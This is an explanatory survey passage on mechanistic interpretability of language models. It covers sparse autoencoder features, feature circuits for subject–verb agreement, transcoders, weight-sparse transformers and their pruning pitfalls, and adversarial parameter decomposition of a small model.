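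One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron is equivalent, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The SAE is not trained on what the model does with the activations, so the effect on predictions is independent evidence that the feature is real.

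Bricken and colleagues picked that example because it is easy to check. To assess typical features, one of them rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, using samples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. The gap was smaller in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and had to distinguish the tokens it promotes from random ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

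The features could reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another dictionary. Most of the new dictionary's features were for single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the rest.

The dictionary explains only part of what the MLP block does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the block provides. With one of the largest dictionaries, the model kept 94.5%. The team expects a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last.

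### How many features are there?

The smallest dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*.

Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another on digits. A separate feature for digits makes sense because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a lone digit cannot start with a digit. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the team decoded the strings and found, unexpectedly, that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

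Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features and that a small dictionary summarises it. If so, the size of the dictionary matters little, because a small one gives a true but less detailed account. However, the features do not form a neat tree, because they merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next. One large dictionary has more than a hundred features mainly for the word "the" in different contexts.

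Fel and colleagues' work on curve detectors suggests another explanation, which is that an SAE cuts a continuous feature into pieces and there is no correct number of pieces. Bricken and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that features like those for "the" form a two-dimensional family, with one dimension for the token and one for the context.

### Features in a second trained model

If features belong to the model and not to the SAE, they should recur in a retrained model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, then trained a corresponding SAE on it. For each feature in the first model, they looked for the feature in the second whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The Arabic feature's closest match had a correlation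 of 0.91.

The features' effects on the logits matched less well, with a correlation of 0.23 for the Arabic pair. Both features strongly promote Arabic characters, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens look like noise and differ between the models. When the team counted only effects on tokens that actually came next, features that fired together also tended to help with the same predictions.

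This is good evidence that many features survive a change of seed, but weaker evidence about how stable the dictionaries are. Each model had its own dictionary, trained on different text, so a feature without a close match may be missing from the other model or may only have been split differently by that model's dictionary. Retraining the dictionary on one unchanged model would separate the two explanations. The "double curve" feature shrank in Gorton's retrained SAEs for InceptionV1, which suggests that at least some features depend on how one trains the dictionary.

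### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M, whose six layers allow longer computations than one layer does. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention layer and MLP block and on the residual stream after every layer. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, the next word after "The athlete that the managers like" should be "does", not "do".

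They write each activation as

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

where f_i is the strength of feature i, v_i its direction, b a constant vector and ε whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Every f_i and every ε becomes a node in the graph. A node's score is the change in the model's preference between the two verbs when the node takes the value it has on a prompt with the opposite subject, such as "athletes". Marks and colleagues estimated these scores from gradients at ten points between the two values, because ordinary attribution patching underestimated the effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

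Keeping the reconstruction error ε makes the parts add up to exactly the original activation, so the researchers are still studying the original Pythia-70M. Dropping ε would damage the model considerably, since replacing the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58. That still counts as recovering 92–97% of the loss, but only because the baseline is a model whose residual stream is set to zero, which ruins the model.

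A circuit of features needs fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the model's performance on the task, while a circuit of neurons needs about 1,500 to account for half. Part of this advantage comes from the error nodes, since each one is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. The feature circuits perform much worse without the error nodes for the residual stream. But removing a few features destroyed the model's ability to do the task even when all the error nodes stayed in place, so the features must carry information that the errors do not.

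The comparison also puts neurons at a disadvantage, because Marks and colleagues count each axis of the residual stream and of the attention outputs as a neuron. By contrast, the sparse neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues consist of true MLP neurons.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including nodes until 86 remained, which made the circuit small enough to read. Features at the subject, "athlete", detect that it is singular, and some of them feed features that promote singular verbs in general. In another route, features at "that" detect the start of the relative clause between the subject and the verb. At the end of the clause, attention brings in the subject's number, which activates features for the matching verb form.

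The account of this circuit is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so it covers about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuits that cover most of the behaviour are larger than anyone has described in full. All the faithfulness scores were computed with the first two layers intact, because features there respond to particular words and would not carry over to new sentences.

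The circuit does carry over to other grammatical structures. The circuit for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" shares more than 85% of its features with the one for relative clauses, and many of the shared features detect the start of either kind of phrase. The overlap is smaller with the circuits for sentences where nothing separates the subject from its verb.

### Removing an unwanted cue

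Researchers can also use a feature circuit to predict how an edit will change the model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender as easily as profession.

They found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier and read the texts on which each feature fires. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, including one that fires on words about women and promotes "husband" and "née". They kept others, such as one for nursing terms like "RN". The table shows accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier that ignores gender would predict gender correctly 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations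 of gender and profession, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
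| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier does about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no labelled examples of male nurses. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender. This supports the feature descriptions more strongly than ratings do, because wrong descriptions would have led the researchers to remove the wrong features. The neuron result is weaker evidence, because if a behaviour is spread over many more neurons than features, removing 55 neurons is a much smaller change than removing the features. The test also covered only one obvious cue and two professions.

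Marks and colleagues then automated the first step by grouping passages on which Pythia-70M's internal state is similar and tracing a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group consisted of numbered sequences. Its circuit combines narrow induction features, such as one that recognises a pattern like "Chapter 3 … Chapter" and copies the 3, with general features that increment many numbers and letters, so the model predicts "4". In another group, the model predicts "to", using one mechanism for phrases like "excited to" and another for phrases like "asked us to". The researchers regard evaluating these automatically traced circuits as an open problem.

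### Reading links from the weights

All these scores are specific to particular prompts. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block activates some feature after it. Patching can show this on one prompt, but it can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish ones always do. Thousands of neurons lie between the two features, and how much a small change in the first changes the second depends on the input.

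Dunefsky and colleagues avoid this by replacing the MLP block with a transcoder. It computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so that a few active features reproduce the block's output. Each feature reads along a vector e, its row of W_enc, and writes a vector d, its column of W_dec. What feature i in one layer adds to the input of feature j in a later layer is then

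z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only the activation z_i depends on the prompt. If d_i · e_j is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 to feature j's input on any prompt. To build a circuit, the researchers start from one feature, keep the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat this for each of those. Multiplying e_j by the model's token vectors shows which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the researchers could identify it as a feature for mostly Polish surnames before looking at any text.

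Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, too small a difference to favour either.

However, the model may not use every link found in its weights. The dot product d_i · e_j can be large by accident, as can the virtual weights between neurons. Turner and colleagues note that in an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit.

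The path between two features may also pass through an attention head. With W_OV for the head's output-value matrix, the contribution from an earlier token s is

(attention to s) × (W_OVᵀ e_j · x_s)

The formula takes the attention as given. It explains what the head moves, but not why the head attends to s.

### Greater-than again, with cross-layer transcoders

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read the input of one MLP block and help predict the outputs of that block and all later ones. For a single prompt, the active features and the links between them form an *attribution graph*. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring learned features, several groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings.

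The interpretability company Goodfire chose the greater-than task for *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* because Hanna and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small does it. Goodfire's transcoder has 589,824 features across the twelve layers, of which about 79 are active at a time. Its token accuracy is 59%, which presumably means that GPT-2 still makes the same top prediction on 59% of tokens when the transcoder replaces all its MLP blocks. In the graph, the researchers add back, as an error node, the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as Marks and colleagues did.

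They traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected the features with the greatest influence on the most likely answers, and then varied the start year. The table describes five of these features.

| Active for start years | Years it promotes | Where it fires in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| almost any | above 12, and most strongly above 60 | larger years in passages full of dates |
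| 06 to 14 | 10 to 30 | before larger numbers in a sequence |
| 11 only | around 11 | before numbers under 30 |
| under 27 | low ones, against the task | before numbers under 31 |
| odd ones | even ones | between opposites, as in "pros and cons" |

Hanna and colleagues found neurons that adjust to the start year and together produce a cutoff. Goodfire's most influential feature hardly adjusts, and promotes 62 even when the war starts in 1790. Other features look more like entries in a lookup table. Feature splitting could produce such features, since a dictionary with 16 times as many features as there are MLP neurons has room for a separate feature for each small range of years. Choosing the features from one prompt, with a start year of 11, would also favour features for numbers near 11. Goodfire suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

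The researchers also did not test the features by ablating them, and several features' effects on the logits did not match the texts that activate them most. The replication shows that the method finds number features relevant to the task without hand-designed experiments, but not whether GPT-2 compares years in the way the graph suggests.

The design also rewards a cross-layer transcoder for skipping steps. Suppose feature f in layer 3 activates feature g in layer 6, which writes a vector w. Both features count towards the sparsity penalty. If f instead writes w into layer 6 directly, g can stay off, which lowers the penalty without changing the output. The graph then contains one step where the model takes two. The February 2026 post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed on GreaterWrong's *transformer circuits* page, is about such incentives.

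### Replacing attention as well

SAEs can cover attention layers, as those for Pythia-70M did. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) placed them on every part of GPT-2 that writes to the residual stream, so that the stream at any point is a sum of features and error terms. These SAEs describe the output of attention layers, but not what determines where a head attends.

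In November 2026, nuppal, in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, set out to replace all of GPT-2's attention layers and MLP blocks with transcoders. Each layer gets one for the MLP block, one for the values that attention moves, and a pair for the queries and keys. The pair learns sparse features for the current token and for the earlier ones, and rebuilds a head's query q̂ and key k̂ from them. The attention score is then

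q̂ · k̂ / 8 = Σ a_i a_j (u_i · u_j) / 8 + terms from the constant offsets

where a_i and a_j are the strengths of a query feature and a key feature, and u_i and u_j are the vectors they write. As with MLP transcoders, the dot product is the same for every prompt, so one can state which pairs of features make the head attend. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, which gives 100 to 400 pairs for each score.

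nuppal judges these transcoders by how well they reproduce the head's attention pattern. This is a demanding standard, because the softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights. An error of 0.7 in one score is enough to double or halve the attention to that token relative to another.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has applied a similar approach to a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. Its *complete replacement models*, which Neuronpedia hosts under *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, add attention nodes to the attribution graph.

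## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

A circuit traced through transcoders may partly reflect the transcoders rather than the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training small language models in which almost all the weights are zero. Each neuron in these *weight-sparse* models reads from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, whereas a neuron in an ordinary (*dense*) model reads from all of them. The remaining weights should then be connections the model uses.

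### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 in design but learn only from Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, or *channels*. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the k largest entries of each weight matrix, ignoring sign, and set the others to zero:

W ← top k entries of (W + ΔW)

ΔW is the ordinary training update. It applies to every weight, including those at zero, so a zero weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. Training starts with no weights forced to zero, and k shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also add a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the few nonzero weights don't have to store this information.

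They then wrote 20 tasks that require the model to choose between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A node is a single neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or a place where a block reads or writes one channel. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. The nodes in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit were whole attention heads, which are much larger.

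To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give each node i a switch s_i that is either 1 or 0, and replace the node's activation x_i with

s_i x_i + (1 − s_i) x̄_i

where x̄_i is the node's average over the training text, so switching a node off ablates it. The search adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c sets the price of a node. The model's weights don't change. Because a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, the search borrows the slope of a smooth curve. The final circuit is the smallest one found with a task loss of 0.15, which means that it gives the right token a probability of about 86% on (geometric) average.

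### How one circuit closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form one token, so the circuit has to find that token and copy the type of quotation mark it contains.

The first MLP block uses two neurons. One is a quote detector, whose output in channel 985 is positive for both single and double opening marks. The other classifies the mark, and its output in channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

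At each position, a head in layer 10 takes its key from the quote detector and its value from the classifier. On this task, the query at the last token is positive and nearly the same whatever that token is, so most of the attention goes to the position with the largest key, which is the opening mark. The head's output is therefore close to the value at the opening mark. A positive output leads to a double closing mark and a negative output to a single one.

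The two neurons and the head's key and value coordinates have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The others may matter on other text. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the whole training distribution and found that only some kept the same meaning. In one example, which they chose because it was especially clean, a node that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere.

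### A mistake predicted from a circuit

In another task, the model must close a list with one or two square brackets, depending on whether the list is nested. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A head in layer 4 then compares this average with a threshold.

Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 to the signal. The signal averages 0.2 over a nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens, and 0.1 over a flat list of the same length with one. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake on long lists. They could also make it treat a flat list as nested by putting a comment with unmatched opening brackets before it.

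A wrong explanation would probably not predict such specific errors. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which is some evidence that they count brackets in a similar way. However, the explanation leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that Gao and colleagues judged redundant. They traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

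### Smaller circuits and what they cost

Gao and colleagues tested whether sparsity makes circuits smaller in general by comparing a sparse and a dense model that predict Python equally well. They pruned both models to a range of target losses and averaged the number of edges over the tasks. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuits are also necessary for the tasks, since fixing only the circuits' nodes at their average values severely damaged the model's performance.

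Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the connections could go in more places and each neuron had fewer of them. Longer training generally improved the predictions but made the circuits larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost" and describes having to train a new model as a downside he accepts to get clean circuits. According to a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still difficult to keep models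 interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Large parts of the computation in existing sparse models also remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

### Circuits that the full model does not use

Jacob Drori repeated the experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using two-layer models trained on SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

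Drori then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task. In the original task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the nonsense version, the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes. By switching off selected nodes, pruning can apparently build a computation from parts that the model uses for other things.

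Pruning can also change how a real task is done. In the pronoun task, one head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit keeps none of that head's queries or keys, so the head attends equally to all tokens. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond almost only to names. In other circuits, a node classified questions or tracked the gender of a name only after pruning.

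The clearest failure came from prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". Drori pruned on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

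Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, but they would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which removed nodes take values from random training text.

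The bracket explanation holds up fairly well against this criticism because the errors it predicted occurred in the full model. The 16-fold difference is less secure because it was measured by counting edges in pruned circuits. Drori suggests checking whether the difference remains with a better pruning method, and stresses that the results show a flaw in the pruning, not in weight-sparse training.

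### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single nonzero weights from the MLP blocks to find the text on which each weight matters, without using tasks or pruned circuits. They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and collected the tokens where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what those places have in common.

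Two checks score each guess f. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L_off the loss with the weight removed everywhere, L_f the loss when the weight is restored only where f applies, and L_not-f the loss when it is restored only where f does not apply. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not-f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. For example, the description "the token is *import* or *from*" had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0 for one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues. To pass the test, a description must have a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and must apply to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test also requires the result to hold reliably across ten new samples of text.

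| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, while Pythia-70M was trained on much more varied text. Single weights in Pythia-70M also have very small effects on the loss, which makes any description of them harder to confirm. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test, but the sample from Pythia-70M contained no weights with effects that large. Its low score therefore suggests that single weights are the wrong units for a dense model, whose computation may still have readable parts.

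Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also fail the test, though some may have roles that the short functions cannot express. One weight in the quote-closing circuit failed badly when the function could use only the current token, but passed when it could look back eight tokens. The test establishes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, it can reveal detail that a neuron's activations don't show. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

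### Bridges to an ordinary model

These findings would be more useful if sparse models computed in the same way as ordinary, dense ones. Gao and colleagues think transformers may learn the same kinds of circuits whether they are sparse or dense. They found that both kinds of model do well and badly on largely the same tokens, but two models can make the same predictions by different methods.

For a more direct link, they trained a sparse model together with *bridges* to an existing dense model. Before each attention layer and MLP block, one bridge translates the dense model's activations h_dense into the sparse model's, and another translates back:

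f(h_dense) ≈ h_sparse, g(h_sparse) ≈ h_dense

Training also uses mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Each mixed run should predict the same next token as the dense model. Each run crosses only once, so training does not cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a pair of four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that carries the type of quotation mark, and calculated how it would change if a double mark became a single one. They passed this change through the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model end a line with a colon, as if "return True" had been "while True". The probability of a colon rose too, but less steeply.

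These tests show that a feature in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes or uses the feature through the same circuit. Researchers have also found directions for sentiment and truth in dense models without using a sparse model, so successful steering alone is not strong evidence for the bridge. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

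### Does a readable model resemble an ordinary one?

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, measured how much a model's circuits change when it becomes sparser. They trained GPT-2 further until its heads used only 0.22% of the possible connections between tokens, with almost no rise in loss. On the name-completion and greater-than tasks, about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same as before. The overlap in single connections between tokens was only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they aimed to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. But it means that GPT-2's original circuit can't simply be read from the sparse version.

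Removing weights from a finished model may not simplify its circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights in a vision transformer, retrained it, and looked for the nodes behind its decisions about 100 ImageNet classes. Zhang guarded against some of the flaws Drori found, for instance by requiring each circuit to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. The circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's, which contained 15% of all nodes on average. Zhang's models were much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, so the result does not rule out simpler circuits at 99.9% zeros. It does suggest that the small circuits Gao and colleagues found come from training under the sparsity constraint, and were not already present in the dense model among unnecessary weights.

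A dense network can also hide a readable computation by mixing its parts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at once. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate one of these blocks, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. Ordinary models might contain similar mixtures, but this experiment doesn't establish that, because ordinary models aren't trained to imitate a readable MLP. A circuit found in a sparse model is therefore a hypothesis to test in dense models, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists.

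## Decomposing the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model

Weight-sparse training can produce readable circuits, but only in a model trained for the purpose. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the weights of an ordinary dense language model into simple parts. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), works on both attention layers and MLP blocks, and they applied it to every layer at once. A transcoder may compute an MLP block's output differently from the block itself, whereas VPD only divides up the weights the model already has.

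### Splitting a weight matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a *subcomponent*, a matrix of rank one. Given an activation x, it adds U_c, scaled by the dot product V_c · x, to the output, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can represent computations in superposition.

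A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. It relies on *causal importance*, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. A g of 1 means the subcomponent is needed at that token, while a g of 0 means that removing all or any fraction of it should leave the output unchanged. A second neural network learns to predict these values from the model's activations.

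Training aims to make the parts faithful to the weights, meaning that they add up to W. Including Δ guarantees this, and a penalty keeps Δ small. The decomposition should also be minimal, with as few important subcomponents as possible at each token, and *mechanistically faithful*, meaning that removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents leaves the output the same.

Finally, each subcomponent should be simple. Limiting it to a rank-one matrix helps, but such a matrix can still hold two unrelated computations if they never run at the same time. An extra term therefore makes the total penalty slightly higher for one subcomponent that the model needs on half of all tokens than for two that it needs on a quarter each.

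### Why any combination must be removable

Suppose that on some prompt part A raises the logit of the right answer by 5 and part B lowers it by 5.

| Removed | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| A only | −5 |
| B only | +5 |
| Half of B | +2.5 |

A method that only tests removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once can remove A and B together, find no change, and treat both as unimportant. Under VPD's rule, both are important because removing either one alone changes the logit by 5.

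The rule also excludes decompositions that explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hypothetical decomposition with a separate matrix for every training text. Each matrix is tuned to reproduce the model's output on its own text and marked as unimportant on all others. With only the important matrix switched on, every output would match the model's exactly, but the matrices would just be a lookup table. The rule excludes this decomposition because it allows the other matrices to be on as well, and they would interfere with the right one.

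Nobody can test every combination, so training samples them. It multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. An important subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength.

VPD's predecessors worked only on much smaller problems. In *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), every part was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many parts each input would use. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced the rank-one subcomponents and chose r at random. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

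Random choices can miss the worst combinations. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing a random half typically shifts the logit by about 0.5, but removing all the parts that push it up lowers it by 50. VPD therefore also uses an adversary, which adjusts the values of r step by step to change the model's output as much as possible.

An adversary with complete freedom would make the test too strict, because superposition produces many small interference effects that the adversary could combine on any one text. In the evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues required the adversary to use the same r for each subcomponent across 128 texts, so it had to find flaws that affect many inputs.

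### How much of the model survives

The model has four layers with six attention heads each and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. In each layer, they decomposed the query, key, value and attention output matrices and the two MLP matrices, for a total of 24. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 stayed live, meaning their average importance was more than negligible. On average, 205 of these matter at each token.

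The table shows the loss on new text when different parts remain. Every row except the first leaves out Δ.

| What remains | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each one multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
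| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

*Pretraining compute recovered* measures how much of its training the original model needed to reach the decomposition's loss. The about 205 subcomponents with g above 0 give a loss of 2.94, which the original model reached after 11.8% of its training. The other 88% lowered the loss by only 0.23, because loss falls quickly at first and slowly later. A small gap in loss can therefore represent most of what the model learned after its early training.

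A weaker baseline hides this gap, as it did for the SAEs on Pythia-70M. Compared with guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens (a loss of 10.83), the same subcomponents recover 97% of the model's improvement in loss. Few researchers report recovered compute, but an SAE with 16 million features recovered 10% of GPT-4's training compute when it replaced the activations of a single layer. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their result favourable by comparison, though this assumes that both models were trained about equally efficiently.

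The adversary exposes a larger problem. The next table gives the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. It is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all 24 matrices to zero gives about 67. A long enough search can therefore wreck the model by changing only parts that the method labels unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand unlimited searching, but they expect that a better one could withstand much more. They also do not know how robust a decomposition must be before explanations of single predictions can be combined into an account of the whole model.

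The importance values also come from a network that nobody has interpreted. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model. It takes the whole text as input, including tokens after the current one, which the language model cannot use. The subcomponents are pieces of the original weights, but the choice of which ones matter at a token depends on this other network.

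### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually describe attention one head at a time. In this model's second layer, one head fits the description of a previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before. But other heads in the layer also attend there, and VPD can show what they have in common. It splits head h's attention score between the current token t and an earlier token s into pairs of subcomponents:

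score = Σ (V_c · x_t) (U_c,h · R U_k,h) (V_k · x_s)

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and k over the key subcomponents. U_c,h is the part of a write vector that belongs to head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. All heads share the read directions V, so one pair can act in several heads at once.

The layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents. Query 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens, and key 329 on 99.8%. Because both are almost always in use, their combined contribution to the attention score depends mainly on the distance between tokens. In several heads, it is large for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query 316, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference.

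Query 316 also works with key 119, which matters on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair acts over longer distances and directs attention to the last boundary in the text. Removing query 316 disables both pairs, so that ablation alone cannot show that the effect depends on key 329. Subtracting only the term for query 316 and key 329 from the attention scores isolates their interaction, and this also removed the attention to recent tokens.

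The heads seem to read largely different parts of the residual stream, so together they may copy more information from the previous token than a single head could. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak.

Query subcomponent 308 is more selective and responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key subcomponent for "it" and another mainly for "there" to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The detector is crude, because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

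### Tracing one prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues optimised the importance values again to preserve only the probability of "her". They then linked the remaining subcomponents with gradient estimates, much as attribution patching does. They counted only direct effects and weighted each by the causal importance of the earlier subcomponent.

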